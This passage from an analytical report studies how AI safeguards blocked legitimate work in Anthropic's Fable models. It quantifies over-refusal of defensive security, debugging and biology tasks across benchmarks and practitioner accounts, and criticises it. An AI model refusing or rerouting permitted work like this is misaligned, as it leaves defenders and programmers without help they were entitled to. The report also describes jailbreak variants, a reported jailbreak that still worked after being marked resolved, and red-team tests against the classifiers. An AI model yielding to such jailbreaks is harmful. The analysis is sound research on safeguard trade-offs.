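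The counts support the idea that a patch aimed too closely at one example leaves room for variants, and they show that skilled attackers use them in practice. A jailbreak patch that blocks only the reported wording resembles an incomplete software fix. Peng and colleagues' finding that simple text patterns worked poorly on altered attacks is consistent with this.

But these counts don't show how often attackers move to a variant after a patch. Half of the exploited flaws in early 2022 were variants, but that doesn't mean half of all patches failed or half of all attackers returned. Most patched flaws may never have led to an exploited variant. Stone also counted only detected attacks, and researchers may be quicker to spot an attack that resembles one they know.

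The analogy between jailbreaks and software flaws is weakest in how they can be fixed. A programmer can usually remove the cause of a software flaw, and a thorough repair rarely stops anyone from using the program normally. A more thorough jailbreak patch may block more legitimate work, a drawback Stone didn't need to consider when recommending complete fixes for software flaws.

A jailbreak patch has two advantages over a software patch. Attackers can often compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the developer changed, but they can't inspect a classifier on a company's servers. The company can also update the classifier for everyone at once, while many people take months to install software updates. Both differences should slow attackers down, though neither affects someone who switches to another model.

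### A jailbreak that Anthropic had marked as resolved

Attackers don't need a new route if the old one still works. A security researcher says this happened with a jailbreak reported to Anthropic, according to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item from 5 December that links to the magazine IEEE Spectrum. The researcher found seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude, and told Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before the company's stock market debut in November, the researcher tried one of them again, and exactly the same prompts worked.

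The researcher is very probably David Kuszmar. The Greek report calls the jailbreak "Inception", and CERT/CC credits Kuszmar with reporting a jailbreak of that name. In July, Kuszmar (2026) described several ways past the safeguards of nearly all major models in *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*. July therefore seems to be when Kuszmar publicised the work, not when Anthropic first heard of it. According to CERT/CC, Anthropic was notified on 6 March 2025, and the jailbreak became public that April. If this is the jailbreak in the Greek report, Anthropic had known about it for some 20 months.

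CERT/CC wrote that various companies had changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but it had received no statement from Anthropic and listed the company's status as unknown. Anthropic may never have made a patch, may have protected one model and lost that protection when it released the next, or may have closed the report because it considered the problem minor. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks low in severity on their own but warned that a motivated attacker could use them for malicious purposes.

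This is one person's account, and one successful retest isn't enough to tell how often the prompts work. Anyone who kept the original prompts could easily check by running them many times on each Claude model released since March 2025. A sudden rise in the success rate with a new model would suggest that Anthropic had lost an earlier fix, which regression tests should catch.

### What is observed and what is inferred

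Of the three kinds of displacement, only the move to a variant was directly observed in the evidence here, when Google saw an attacker do it after a refusal. The 2023 data also show that the popularity of different jailbreaks changed gradually, but not who switched or why. The evidence for displacement to other models comes from tests of what those models will do and from groups that already used several. The evidence for displacement to ordinary hacking tools is that attackers already had them. None of these observations follows the same attackers from before a patch to after it, so none gives a value for d, the share of blocked attackers who succeed another way.

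The inference is strongest for tasks that other models will do without a jailbreak and weakest for flaws that only the most capable model can find.

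## Measured changes in false positives on deployed systems

Blocked requests appear in the developer's logs and in benchmark results, so they are easier to count than attackers who go elsewhere. Anthropic has published several counts for its Fable models since June 2026, and outside testers have run the models on fixed sets of tasks. The counts use different units and baselines, so they can't be combined into one series.

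### What Anthropic's figures count

| Month (2026) | Model | Figure | What it counts | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Fable 5 | Under 5% | Sessions in which a safeguard triggered | No comparison |
| August | Fable 5 | About 85% fewer | Biology fallbacks, in tests across Anthropic's products | Fable 5 before the update |
| September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer | Cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code | Fable 5's earlier safeguards |
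| November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer (cybersecurity 60%, biology 40%) | Blocks in early tests on three products | Fable 5.1 |

Only the June figure is a level. The others are percentage changes, which don't show how often users still get blocked.

At launch in June, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure covers safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train a rival model on Fable 5's answers. A session counts once whether the safeguards trigger on one request or on all of them. Counting sessions gives much higher rates than counting requests. If each request had an independent 0.05% chance of being blocked, about 4.9% of 100-request sessions would contain at least one block. This is one reason not to compare Anthropic's figure with the 0.05% of traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' system refused.

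The August figure comes from a retuning of the biology classifier. Anthropic had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and it expected the update to help most with everyday health and educational questions, such as interpreting lab results. The classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists could not yet use the model for research. A biology student may therefore find that nearly all the blocks are gone, while a virologist notices little change.

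A small independent test shows how broad the original biology classifier was. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, apparently from June, tested Fable 5 on 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. The safeguards blocked 43, including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology. They blocked none on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The test gives security staff little reassurance, because zero blocks in 15 security questions is compatible with a true block rate as high as 20%, and exam questions about security concepts are very different from work on code.

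Kelly's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a post for a company that sells monitoring software, says that in September Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) also reported 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions. That is probably the August improvement reported again, because Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. If so, applying the 85% reduction twice would be wrong.

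*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the November figures cover Anthropic's Claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork. If cybersecurity and biology accounted for all the blocks, an overall fall of 55% would mean about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks had been for cybersecurity. This is a rough estimate, since Anthropic rounded the percentages and also blocks requests for other reasons.

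The two 60% falls in cybersecurity blocks cannot safely be multiplied to conclude that blocks fell to 16% of their original level, because the September figure is an average per Claude Code session and the November figure covers three products.

OpenAI warned in September that the safeguards on its Astra model might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work that "does not appear directly related to cybersecurity". The passages Kelly quotes contain no rate, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's figures.

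### Refusal rates in the system cards

Anthropic's system cards contain much lower figures that are easy to mistake for the products' false-positive rates. The card for Fable 5.1 gives refusal rates for harmless requests on sensitive subjects, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. With Claude.ai's standard instructions, Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% of these requests, Fable 5 refused 0.59% and Claude Opus 5 refused 0.47%. Without them, Fable 5.1 refused none and Fable 5 refused 0.01%.

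Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards it uses in production, so the tests measure how often the model itself declines. The July patch changed a classifier outside the model, so it could not have affected the results. A programmer whose request the classifier blocks gets no help, even if the model would have answered.

### BridgeBench and the cost of a fallback

Outside testers re-ran their benchmarks when Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the new classifier. The most dramatic result came from BridgeBench, an independent coding benchmark, where Fable 5's debugging score fell from 86.2 in June to 25.9. The safeguards sent nine of the twelve debugging tasks to Opus 4.8, and BridgeBench gave each of those a zero.

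Nine out of twelve is 75%, but twelve tasks are too few for a precise estimate. The Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a proportion from a small sample, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (0.75), n is the number of tasks (12) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 0.689 ± 0.222, so the classifier might block anywhere from about 47% to 91% of similar tasks. This range accounts only for chance. It assumes the twelve tasks are a random sample of debugging work, but benchmark designers usually pick tasks hard enough to separate good models from bad ones.

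Because each fallback counts as zero, the score measures access to Fable 5 rather than the quality of the answers users received. Opus 4.8 may have solved some of the nine tasks. If it had averaged 60 points out of 100 on them, and all twelve tasks counted equally, the overall score would have been about 71 instead of 25.9.

The score also suggests that the model itself had not got worse. Three perfect marks of 100 and nine zeros average exactly 25, slightly less than the reported 25.9, so BridgeBench's score can't be a plain average of marks out of 100. But Fable 5 must have done very well on the three tasks it was allowed to finish. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) likewise attributed the July complaints that the model had become "dumber" to a classifier sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8, not to a change in the model.

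Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows how much the scoring rule can affect results. Vals AI, an independent tester, ran the September model with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. It published one set of scores that includes the fallback answers and another that counts every fallback as a failure. The last two columns of the table are derived from those scores.

| Benchmark | Tasks with a fallback | Score with fallback answers | Score with fallbacks as failures | Passed with a fallback | Passed without one |
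|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work at a command line) | 23 of 267 | 85.0% | 79.0% | 16 of 23 (70%) | 211 of 244 (86%) |
| SRE Bench (keeping online services running) | 195 of 262 | 22.9% | 10.7% | 32 of 195 (16%) | 28 of 67 (42%) |

On Terminal-Bench, users sent to a weaker model still usually got a working solution. On SRE Bench, the fallback rarely succeeded, although some of the difference between 16% and 42% may be because the safeguards blocked harder tasks. Counting every fallback as a failure overstates the loss on both benchmarks, but treating fallbacks as normal answers ignores that users didn't get the model they asked for.

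### Why other re-runs found smaller changes

Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports a before-and-after comparison on more varied work. Fable 5's score on APEX-SWE, Mercor's software engineering benchmark, fell by about 10 points to 54.8%, still 9.5 points ahead of Opus 4.8. Nearly all of the fall came from Observability tasks, in which the model debugs a system using data the system produces while running. The success rate on these tasks fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. On Integration tasks, the benchmark's other part, it fell only from 61.33% to 59.33%.

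The fall in the Observability score is consistent with different blocking rates, depending on how Mercor handled blocked tasks. If Mercor counted every block as a failure, and the blocked tasks were as hard as the others, blocking 28% of the tasks would explain the fall. If Opus 4.8 answered the blocked tasks instead, the classifier would have had to block about 74% of them, because Opus 4.8 scored about 26 points below Fable 5 in Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). Mercor's description of the patch mentions routing to Opus 4.8, which makes the higher estimate more plausible. That estimate is also close to BridgeBench's 75%, though two rough estimates from different tasks could agree by accident.

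Mercor found almost no change on APEX-Agents, which tests professional work outside software engineering. Fable 5 solved 243 of 480 tasks after its return, compared with 246 before, a difference well within the margin of error. The patch therefore seems to have affected debugging heavily and most other work very little, which fits Anthropic's warning about coding and debugging.

This also explains how BridgeBench could report a collapse while Arena, which evaluates models on tasks its users submit, found small changes, some of them upward. Arena's agent tests use a wide range of real tasks, and most probably look nothing like a hard debugging problem. Suppose 2% of tasks do, the classifier blocks three-quarters of those, and each block lowers the chance of success by 20 percentage points. The overall success rate then falls by 0.3 percentage points. A stricter classifier is unlikely to raise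 scores, so the upward changes suggest that other factors affected Arena's scores at least as much as the patch did.

Both results can be right. Arena's better reflects what an average user noticed, while BridgeBench's and Mercor's better reflect what happened to people who debug complicated systems all day. None of the testers ran a representative sample of security work.

### Separating the July patch from the launch safeguards

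A high block rate in July does not by itself show that the patch caused it, because Anthropic had set a wide safety margin for Fable 5 at launch and testers were already running into it in June. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gathered their results. Artificial Analysis, which compares models, saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them. Vals AI found that it refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

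Anyone who first tested Fable 5 in July would have counted these blocks along with any that the patch added. To isolate the patch's effect, a tester needs results from before and after it, on the same tasks, with the same scoring and the same rule for fallbacks. The fallback rule matters because Anthropic's own apps automatically sent blocked prompts to Opus 4.8, while developers who connected to the model directly got a refusal unless they had switched the fallback on. A tester who used one access method in June and the other in July could record a large change even if the classifier had stayed the same.

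BridgeBench's result passes this test fairly well if its tasks and scoring stayed the same. Fable 5 scored 86.2 in June. With marks out of 100 and roughly equal weights, two zeros among the twelve tasks would have limited that score to about 83, so at most one task can have fallen back in June, compared with nine in July. An increase that large on the same tasks is very unlikely to be chance.

Mercor's comparison is stronger because it covers several kinds of work, but its June results are not entirely consistent. Mercor first scored Fable 5 at 45.0% on APEX-Agents, averaging 22.6 steps per task, and later listed the original model at 43.6% and 14.3 steps. It may have re-run the June model or changed the set-up. The difference in scores is within the margin of error, so it does not change the finding that this kind of work was largely unaffected.

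Even a careful comparison of June with July includes the effects of everything else Anthropic changed in those weeks. Soon after the launch, Fortune (2026) reported that the company would show users when a different safeguard, which restricts help with developing advanced AI models, was active. Anthropic warned that users might get more false positives while it refined those classifiers. It had estimated that the restrictions would affect about 0.03% of traffic, so they probably explain little of the fall in debugging scores. Still, June tests run before that change would give a slightly different baseline from tests run after it.

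The best way to measure the combined effect of safeguards is to test one model with and without them. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable 5.1 has the public safeguards and Mythos 5.1 has looser ones for vetted users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. According to paddo, Anthropic attributed the 5.1-point difference to cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. This is strong evidence that the safeguards interfere with ordinary work. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the July patch, because it covers all the safeguards together and Anthropic had revised them by then.

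Anthropic could still measure the patch's effect directly by running the June and July classifiers on the same stored requests. Outsiders can't do this because they never had access to the old classifier separately from the service.

The later reductions are hard to compare with the patch for a similar reason. Anthropic's system card compares Fable 5.1's false positives with Fable 5's "at launch", before the July patch. The 60% figure for Claude Code is relative to Fable 5's previous safeguards, which could mean those at launch or those after the July patch. Suppose the safeguards intervened 10 times per 100 sessions at launch, 20 times after the July patch and 8 times in September. The September figure would be 60% below July's but 20% below the launch figure. Blocks would have fallen by either measure, but only the comparison with launch would show that users were better off than before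 the patch.

### Why fewer blocks can leave as many false positives

A count of blocks includes correctly blocked attacks as well as harmless requests. In the earlier invented example of 10,000 requests, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces blocks by 70%, from 590 to 179, but lets through 20 dangerous requests instead of 5. A developer could truthfully announce 70% fewer blocks even though the classifier had become no better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones.

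The number of blocked requests can also fall because the developer has changed its rules, as Anthropic did when it let all users of Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026), a series of coding tests, said the day after the model's release that it "does security work now". Some of the 60% fall in interventions therefore probably comes from permitting more requests rather than judging them more accurately.

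Anthropic uses two definitions of "false positive", and those former blocks may count under one but not the other. The definition in its system card excludes anything the old rules blocked on purpose, while the one in its account of the safety margin includes any harmless prompt that gets blocked.

The mix of people using the model may also change. If those who were blocked most often move to another company's model, blocks per session fall without any improvement in the classifier. Axios quoted the founder of a company that routes requests between models as saying that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. People can also learn which wording triggers a block and avoid it. An experiment that keeps the requests fixed avoids both problems.

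Anthropic ran one such experiment for the Fable 5.1 system card. It sampled security-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 and used a language model to select the purely defensive sessions, such as those spent patching known flaws or responding to a break-in. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less of this traffic than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Because each model was tested on the same sessions, which had been judged harmless, the result is better evidence that false positives fell than the 60% figure is.

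The experiment still has weaknesses. The language model that classified the sessions may have made mistakes, especially where defensive and offensive work look alike. Because it selected purely defensive sessions, the sample probably leaves out much authorised penetration testing. The sample also would not include people who had already moved the relevant work away from Anthropic's models.

### Whether the safeguards still stop attackers

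To show that a looser classifier protects as well as the old one, a developer has to test both on dangerous requests at the thresholds it uses in production. It also has to test both against adaptive attacks, by attackers with equal skill and time. The results should include the technique that the July patch was made to block. Retraining to allow more debugging could easily make that technique work again, since Amazon's researchers began with a request to fix code.

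Anthropic published two kinds of results for Fable 5.1. Its classifiers got the highest possible score on a collection of harmful cybersecurity requests. In a separate test, an automated attacker could call the model up to 400 times per task, see which requests were blocked, and go back and try again. Over eight runs per model, Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

Contracted outside testers also found few weaknesses:

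- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on tasks that required an exploit for a known flaw. It got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Four sessions did end with one, but a less capable model had supplied the critical steps.
- 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that could be used as a weapon.
- Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for 2 of 100 dual-use queries and none of 100 harmful ones.

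This is reasonably good evidence that the looser safeguards had not become easy to beat. However, Anthropic commissioned the work and reported the results, and the outside tests covered only Fable 5.1, so they can't show a small loss of protection compared with Fable 5. Whether the four exploits from Trajectory Labs count as failures depends on the definition of a failure. Anthropic counted the help Fable 5.1 gave as permitted, and said it expected less capable models to do about as well unaided. If that is right, the attacker gained little, but testing it would have required running the same tasks without Fable 5.1.

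For Fable 5.2, Pogorelec reports only the company's statement that the safeguards are as robust as the previous ones. Because attacks are rare, most of the 60% fall in cybersecurity blocks almost certainly came from harmless requests, and possibly all of it did, but a large rise in missed attacks would also barely change the total. If 10 of every 1,000 blocks had been real attacks, blocks could fall from 1,000 to 400 whether the classifier still caught all 10 or only 2.

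## Tests and testimony from security work

Researchers have tested how often models refuse security tasks, and several professionals have described what happened when safeguards blocked their work. None of these tests compared Fable 5 on the same defensive tasks before and after the July patch.

### Requests from a defence competition

The usual measure is the false-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) proposed it for security, using 750 harmless prompts designed to be borderline, and later work such as *PurpCode* (2025) used the same prompts to test newer models. Scores on these prompts don't show how often a model refuses defenders' actual requests.

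*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 requests from real defenders in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B refused 6.6%, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%. Refusal rates also varied widely by task.

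| Task | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a computer's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

System hardening has the highest refusal rate, which is odd because it is one of the most purely defensive tasks. The way the researchers detected refusals may partly explain this. Their software searched each answer for set phrases, including "could be used for" and "potentially dangerous". A helpful answer about which services to switch off on a server could easily contain one of these.

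Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand. The software had flagged half of them as refusals. The researchers judged 35% to be refusals and agreed with the software on 80% of the answers. These figures imply that about 35 of the 100 flagged answers were not refusals and that the software missed about 5 refusals among the other 100. The researchers therefore call their rates upper bounds. But the software flagged a much smaller share of the full set, so missed refusals would matter more there. Applying the same error rates to all 2,390 answers gives a true rate of about 12%, so the overall figure may be roughly right by luck. The rates for individual tasks are less reliable because the errors probably vary by task.

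The models refused 21.8% of prompts with a phrase such as "blue team" (the defending side) or "authorized", compared with 11.6% of the rest. Students may have mentioned their role mainly when a request looked suspicious, so the researchers had a language model remove these phrases and keep the technical content. The refusal rate for those prompts fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the phrases themselves caused some refusals. Attackers often claim to be authorised, and the models may have learned to treat the claim as a sign of misuse.

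The researchers' example of a rewritten prompt also raises a doubt about the data. A student wanted a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train competitors. The exercise is legitimate, but an intruder could use the program just as well. Some of the refusals that the researchers count as mistakes were therefore harder to judge than the word "defensive" suggests.

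A stated purpose can also mislead a model in the other direction. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) describe two requests for identical actions, including collecting files likely to contain passwords and deleting the access logs. Three leading models refused one request and carried out the other because the introductions differed. The researchers recommend judging a request by its technical content and ignoring its stated purpose. An attacker would then gain nothing by leaving out a malicious purpose, but the change would not help a defender whose request has the same content as an attacker's.

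### Tests on the models of 2026

The 2024 competition results mostly reflect how developers had trained the models, but refusals now come largely from separate filters. In *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of dual-use security tasks published in November, the companies' filters and fallbacks accounted for 5,586 of the 5,614 refusals by closed models. A patch to a classifier changes this kind of refusal, so the 2024 results are a poor guide to what the July patch did.

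In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested Fable 5 on 13 July, 12 days after it returned with the new classifier. Their defensive test was a public exercise in which players search a fictional company's security records to reconstruct two attacks. Refusals occurred in 5 of Fable 5's 93 attempts and 2 of Opus 4.8's. Their offensive test was Cybench, a set of puzzles in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find hidden text. Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts before using any tools.

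The safeguards therefore distinguished fairly well between investigating an attack and carrying one out. This is better than many complaints suggest, though students also use such puzzles to learn. Without a run from June, nobody can tell whether the patch contributed to the five refusals.

Much defensive work, including writing proofs of concept, falls between these two kinds of task. Five of the seven closed models in *CyberDualEval* refused every request for a proof of concept. The benchmark classed 587 requests as safe, but these five models could succeed only on the 430 that asked for analysis.

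*MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to the work of people who look for unknown flaws. The researchers gave AI agents two hours to find a weakness in one of 13 Android apps and submit a working exploit. Opus 4.8 refused in 25.0% of its runs and the newer Opus 5 in 42.4%, even though the researchers had Anthropic's verified access for security work. The available records show no refusals by the other three agents, two of which used OpenAI models. The project found 23 previously unreported flaws, of which the apps' developers had confirmed 12 and repaired 7 by publication. However, the instructions cast the agent as an attacker, which gave a classifier more reason to block than an ordinary request to check one's own app.

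Verification seems to have made a larger difference at OpenAI. Kassianik and colleagues ran its GPT-5.6 Sol on the Cybench puzzles before and after their account passed an identity check. The share it solved rose from 9.4% to 87.2%, and before the check it had refused 106 of 117 attempts. The researchers warn that other things may have changed between the runs. Sol's score on the defensive exercise fell from 91.4% to 78.8%, which verification alone would hardly explain. Still, the rise on Cybench is so large that verifying identity probably had a much greater effect than adding a sentence to a prompt can.

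### What security workers reported

The first complaints came before the patch. CSO Online published *Anthropic releases Mythos-class Fable 5 model with safeguards for cyber risks* (2026) on 9 June, the day of the launch. In it, Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, said that Fable 5 had sent his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8 during his initial tests.

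A day later, in *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026) quoted Valentina Palmiotti, a well-known researcher at IBM X-Force, who said the model rejected any request even tangentially about security, including "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Taken literally, this claim is too strong, because the safeguards let through every computer-security question in the small exam test, though none of those questions involved actual security work.

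Lee's account is harder to reconcile with the July test, in which only about 5% of attempts at incident investigation were refused. He may have tried only a few tasks, or Anthropic may have adjusted the classifier in the meantime. The material in the requests could also explain the difference. Players in the public exercise can find most of the answers by searching records, while forensic work can involve pasting in an attacker's code.

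An incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, supports this last explanation. In July an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of the company's systems, and the response team used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), commercial models refused requests that contained real attack commands and exploit code. The team finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own computers. Hugging Face did not name the companies whose models had refused, so the case is not evidence for or against the Fable 5 patch. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) cautions that one disclosure doesn't establish that commercial models generally fail incident responders.

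In early July, after the patch, Katie Moussouris argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that her prediction had come true. Moussouris, who had reviewed Amazon's report, quoted Anthropic's acknowledgement that the new classifier flagged more harmless coding and debugging, and replied that "routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defense." She expected the worst effects at organisations that most need AI's help and will never qualify for Mythos. She accepted that some guardrails should stay, but wanted to remove those most likely to block defenders.

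Her point about debugging is sound, but her post reports no test of her own. She also cites Anthropic's remark that an early classifier was impractical because it refused too much, but that remark was about the 2025 prototype, so it is not evidence about the July patch. The post adds little evidence of how much the patch blocked beyond Anthropic's own admission.

*Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for penetration testing, reports that midway through the project, a component that wrote adversarial prompts for authorised tests began refusing work it had done the week before. Nobody had changed its code, and the review attributes the refusals to a change in the provider's classifier. It discusses the Fable 5 patch as a publicly documented example of such a change, but this does not establish that the patch caused the refusals.

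By November Anthropic had announced two large reductions in blocking, but complaints continued. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), dated 19 November, an Estonian product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in their own product. Claude Code found an oversight that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer could have applied for verified access but objected to the conditions, and instead used EU-hosted open-weight models such as GLM 5.3, which confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked the repair. The post does not name the Claude model, so the block could have come from Fable 5.2 or an older model with different safeguards.

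IBM's *can ai guardrails stop cyber threats* reports that Jeff Crume, an engineer at IBM, where Palmiotti also works, accepts safeguards that may slow people down as just part of the job.

### What a false block costs

The most common harm in these accounts is lost time, which nobody has measured. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) reports a coding experiment that shows how much this loss can depend on the software around the model. OpenAI's filter flagged 43 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's coding tool automatically tried again, and 25 of those runs continued to the end, 23 of them successfully. On Anthropic's models, every outright refusal ended the run. A person can rephrase a refused request and carry on, but an agent working overnight may have stopped hours before anyone notices.

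None of these accounts describes a flaw that went unrepaired, which would be far more serious. Hugging Face finished its analysis, and the Estonian engineer fixed the product. Zhang and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of how many discoveries refusals might prevent. Of the 66 runs with a refusal, 11 still produced a working exploit. About a quarter of runs succeeded across all five agents, and at that rate 66 runs would have produced about 16 exploits. By this estimate, refusals prevented about five successes, though the agents differed in ability. The number of flaws missed would be smaller still, because the agents kept finding the same ones. Three flaws accounted for 57 of the 124 successful runs.

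Even one missed flaw can harm many people if the program is popular. One of the agents discovered that any app on a phone could send a false location to Home Assistant, a home-automation program that can unlock the front door when the owner's phone arrives home. Blocking a search like that could leave people at risk without anyone knowing.

Both Hugging Face and the engineer switched to another model. The switch had one benefit for Hugging Face, because running the model itself kept sensitive evidence inside the company. It later recommended that hosted models keep their safeguards and that defenders keep a vetted model of their own in reserve. Small companies may not have the staff or hardware to run one. Developers also can no longer observe defenders who switch, just as they can't observe attackers who do, and there is no count of how many defenders have left because of false blocks.

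Work that people never attempt is the hardest loss to detect, because someone who expects a refusal may not ask, which leaves no blocked request to count. The engineer also said they wanted to know whether published exploit code would work against their services. Claude told them to use an older model, but that model still resisted. It is unclear whether they ever finished those checks.

### The developer's reply

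Anthropic responds that it deliberately made its safeguards conservative. Dianne Penn, a head of product at the company, said the aim was to give general users this level of intelligence safely, according to CSO Online. Anthropic also pointed out that most sessions never trigger the safeguards and that blocked requests are still sent to Opus 4.8, a capable model.

The first part is a reasonable defence of the launch, because Anthropic might not have released Fable 5 publicly without the margin. People who use the model for financial analysis gained a great deal and lost almost nothing. Security staff also gained on tasks that don't trigger the classifiers. But a low average does little to help someone whose daily work resembles an attack. The argument is also weaker for the July patch than for the original margin, because Fable 5 was already public when Anthropic tightened the safeguards.

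Whether Opus 4.8 is a good enough fallback depends on the task, but it may be for investigations like Lee's. It earned 93.9% of the points in Kassianik and colleagues' defensive exercise, and Fable 5 earned 88.4%. The older model is not necessarily the better investigator, because it may have seen the answers in training. Given only the questions, without the records, Opus 4.8 scored 50.0% and Fable 5 scored 14.6%. Even so, the result gives no sign that sending such work to Opus 4.8 does much damage. Opus 4.8 also solved 76.2% of the offensive puzzles, all of which Fable 5 had refused.

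The reply is weaker for difficult searches for unknown flaws. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview, while earlier work with Opus 4.6 found 22 security-sensitive bugs. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, and the fallback, Opus 4.8, is newer than Opus 4.6, so the ratio exaggerates what a defender would lose by using the fallback. But if even a small part of the gap comes from the model, a defender who gets the weaker one will miss flaws that the stronger one would have found.

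In Davidovich and colleagues' experiment, one protein-design task went entirely to Opus 4.8, which also refused it. Every Claude model they tested refused that task, so switching between them could not help. They also ran general programming tasks with the fallback turned on, apparently after the July patch. Opus 4.8 gave at least one answer in 27.6% of Fable 5's runs and did all the work in 12.9%. Anthropic's system card gives 20.9% for the first figure. The patch may account for some of the difference, but most of the researchers' runs also had extra restrictions on what the agent could do on the computer.

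Users who connect to Fable 5 directly may never reach the fallback. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) logged 1,945 refusals, and the system rerouted none of them to Opus 4.8. In *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate environments in text, Fable 5 refused 80% of the tasks, nearly always citing restrictions on cyber content, and no other model answered in its place. Fable 5.1 improved on this by refusing 41% of the same tasks, but that still left a large share of work outside security unanswered.

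### People missing from the evidence

The people who complained chose to do so, while users whose requests went through rarely post about it. Reporters looking for reactions to a launch also tend to find the most frustrated users. A hundred complaints could come from 1% of 10,000 security workers or from half of 200. Some of the critics also have commercial interests. Moussouris, for example, runs a company that helps others manage vulnerabilities. None of this makes the accounts false, and the Estonian engineer's is specific enough to show that a legitimate repair can be blocked, though not how often that happens.

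The tests can show how often a model blocks requests because the total number of attempts is known, but their tasks may not match daily work. Students in a competition ask different questions from a bank's security team, and solving a puzzle with one hidden answer is unlike spending a week on a company's private code. An employee may also work with the same model for hours, so a single block late in a session can interrupt much more than one question.

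Neither kind of evidence shows how many people silently gave up. A test program records every refusal and moves on to the next task. In a developer's logs, a person who abandoned a repair after being blocked may look the same as one who finished it by hand or took it to another model.

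## How to measure who bears the false-positive costs

None of these tests measures how a patch's false positives are distributed across groups of users. A developer could find out by auditing the patch, ideally before releasing it. Researchers who study toxicity filters, which flag abusive language online, have already worked out most of the methods, because those filters also make more mistakes about some groups than others.

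### The steps of an audit

1. Define the groups of users and the tasks each group does. For a cybersecurity patch, the groups might be penetration testers, incident responders, maintainers of open-source software, other programmers and everyone else.
2. Draw a random sample of requests from each group, including enough of the conversation to make sense of them.
3. Have experts in the field label each request as harmless, harmful or disputed, without seeing what either classifier did with it.
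4. Run the old and new classifiers on the same requests, with the thresholds that the developer uses in production.
5. Estimate the added false-positive rate for each group, with an interval that shows the uncertainty.
6. Multiply the number of added false positives in each group by the average cost of one.
7. Report each group's share of the added blocks and of the added cost.

The labels have to be blind because a labeller who knows that a classifier blocked a request may look for a reason to agree. Small pieces of information can change people's answers. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes an experiment on toxicity labels in which people were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told which dialect its author probably spoke.

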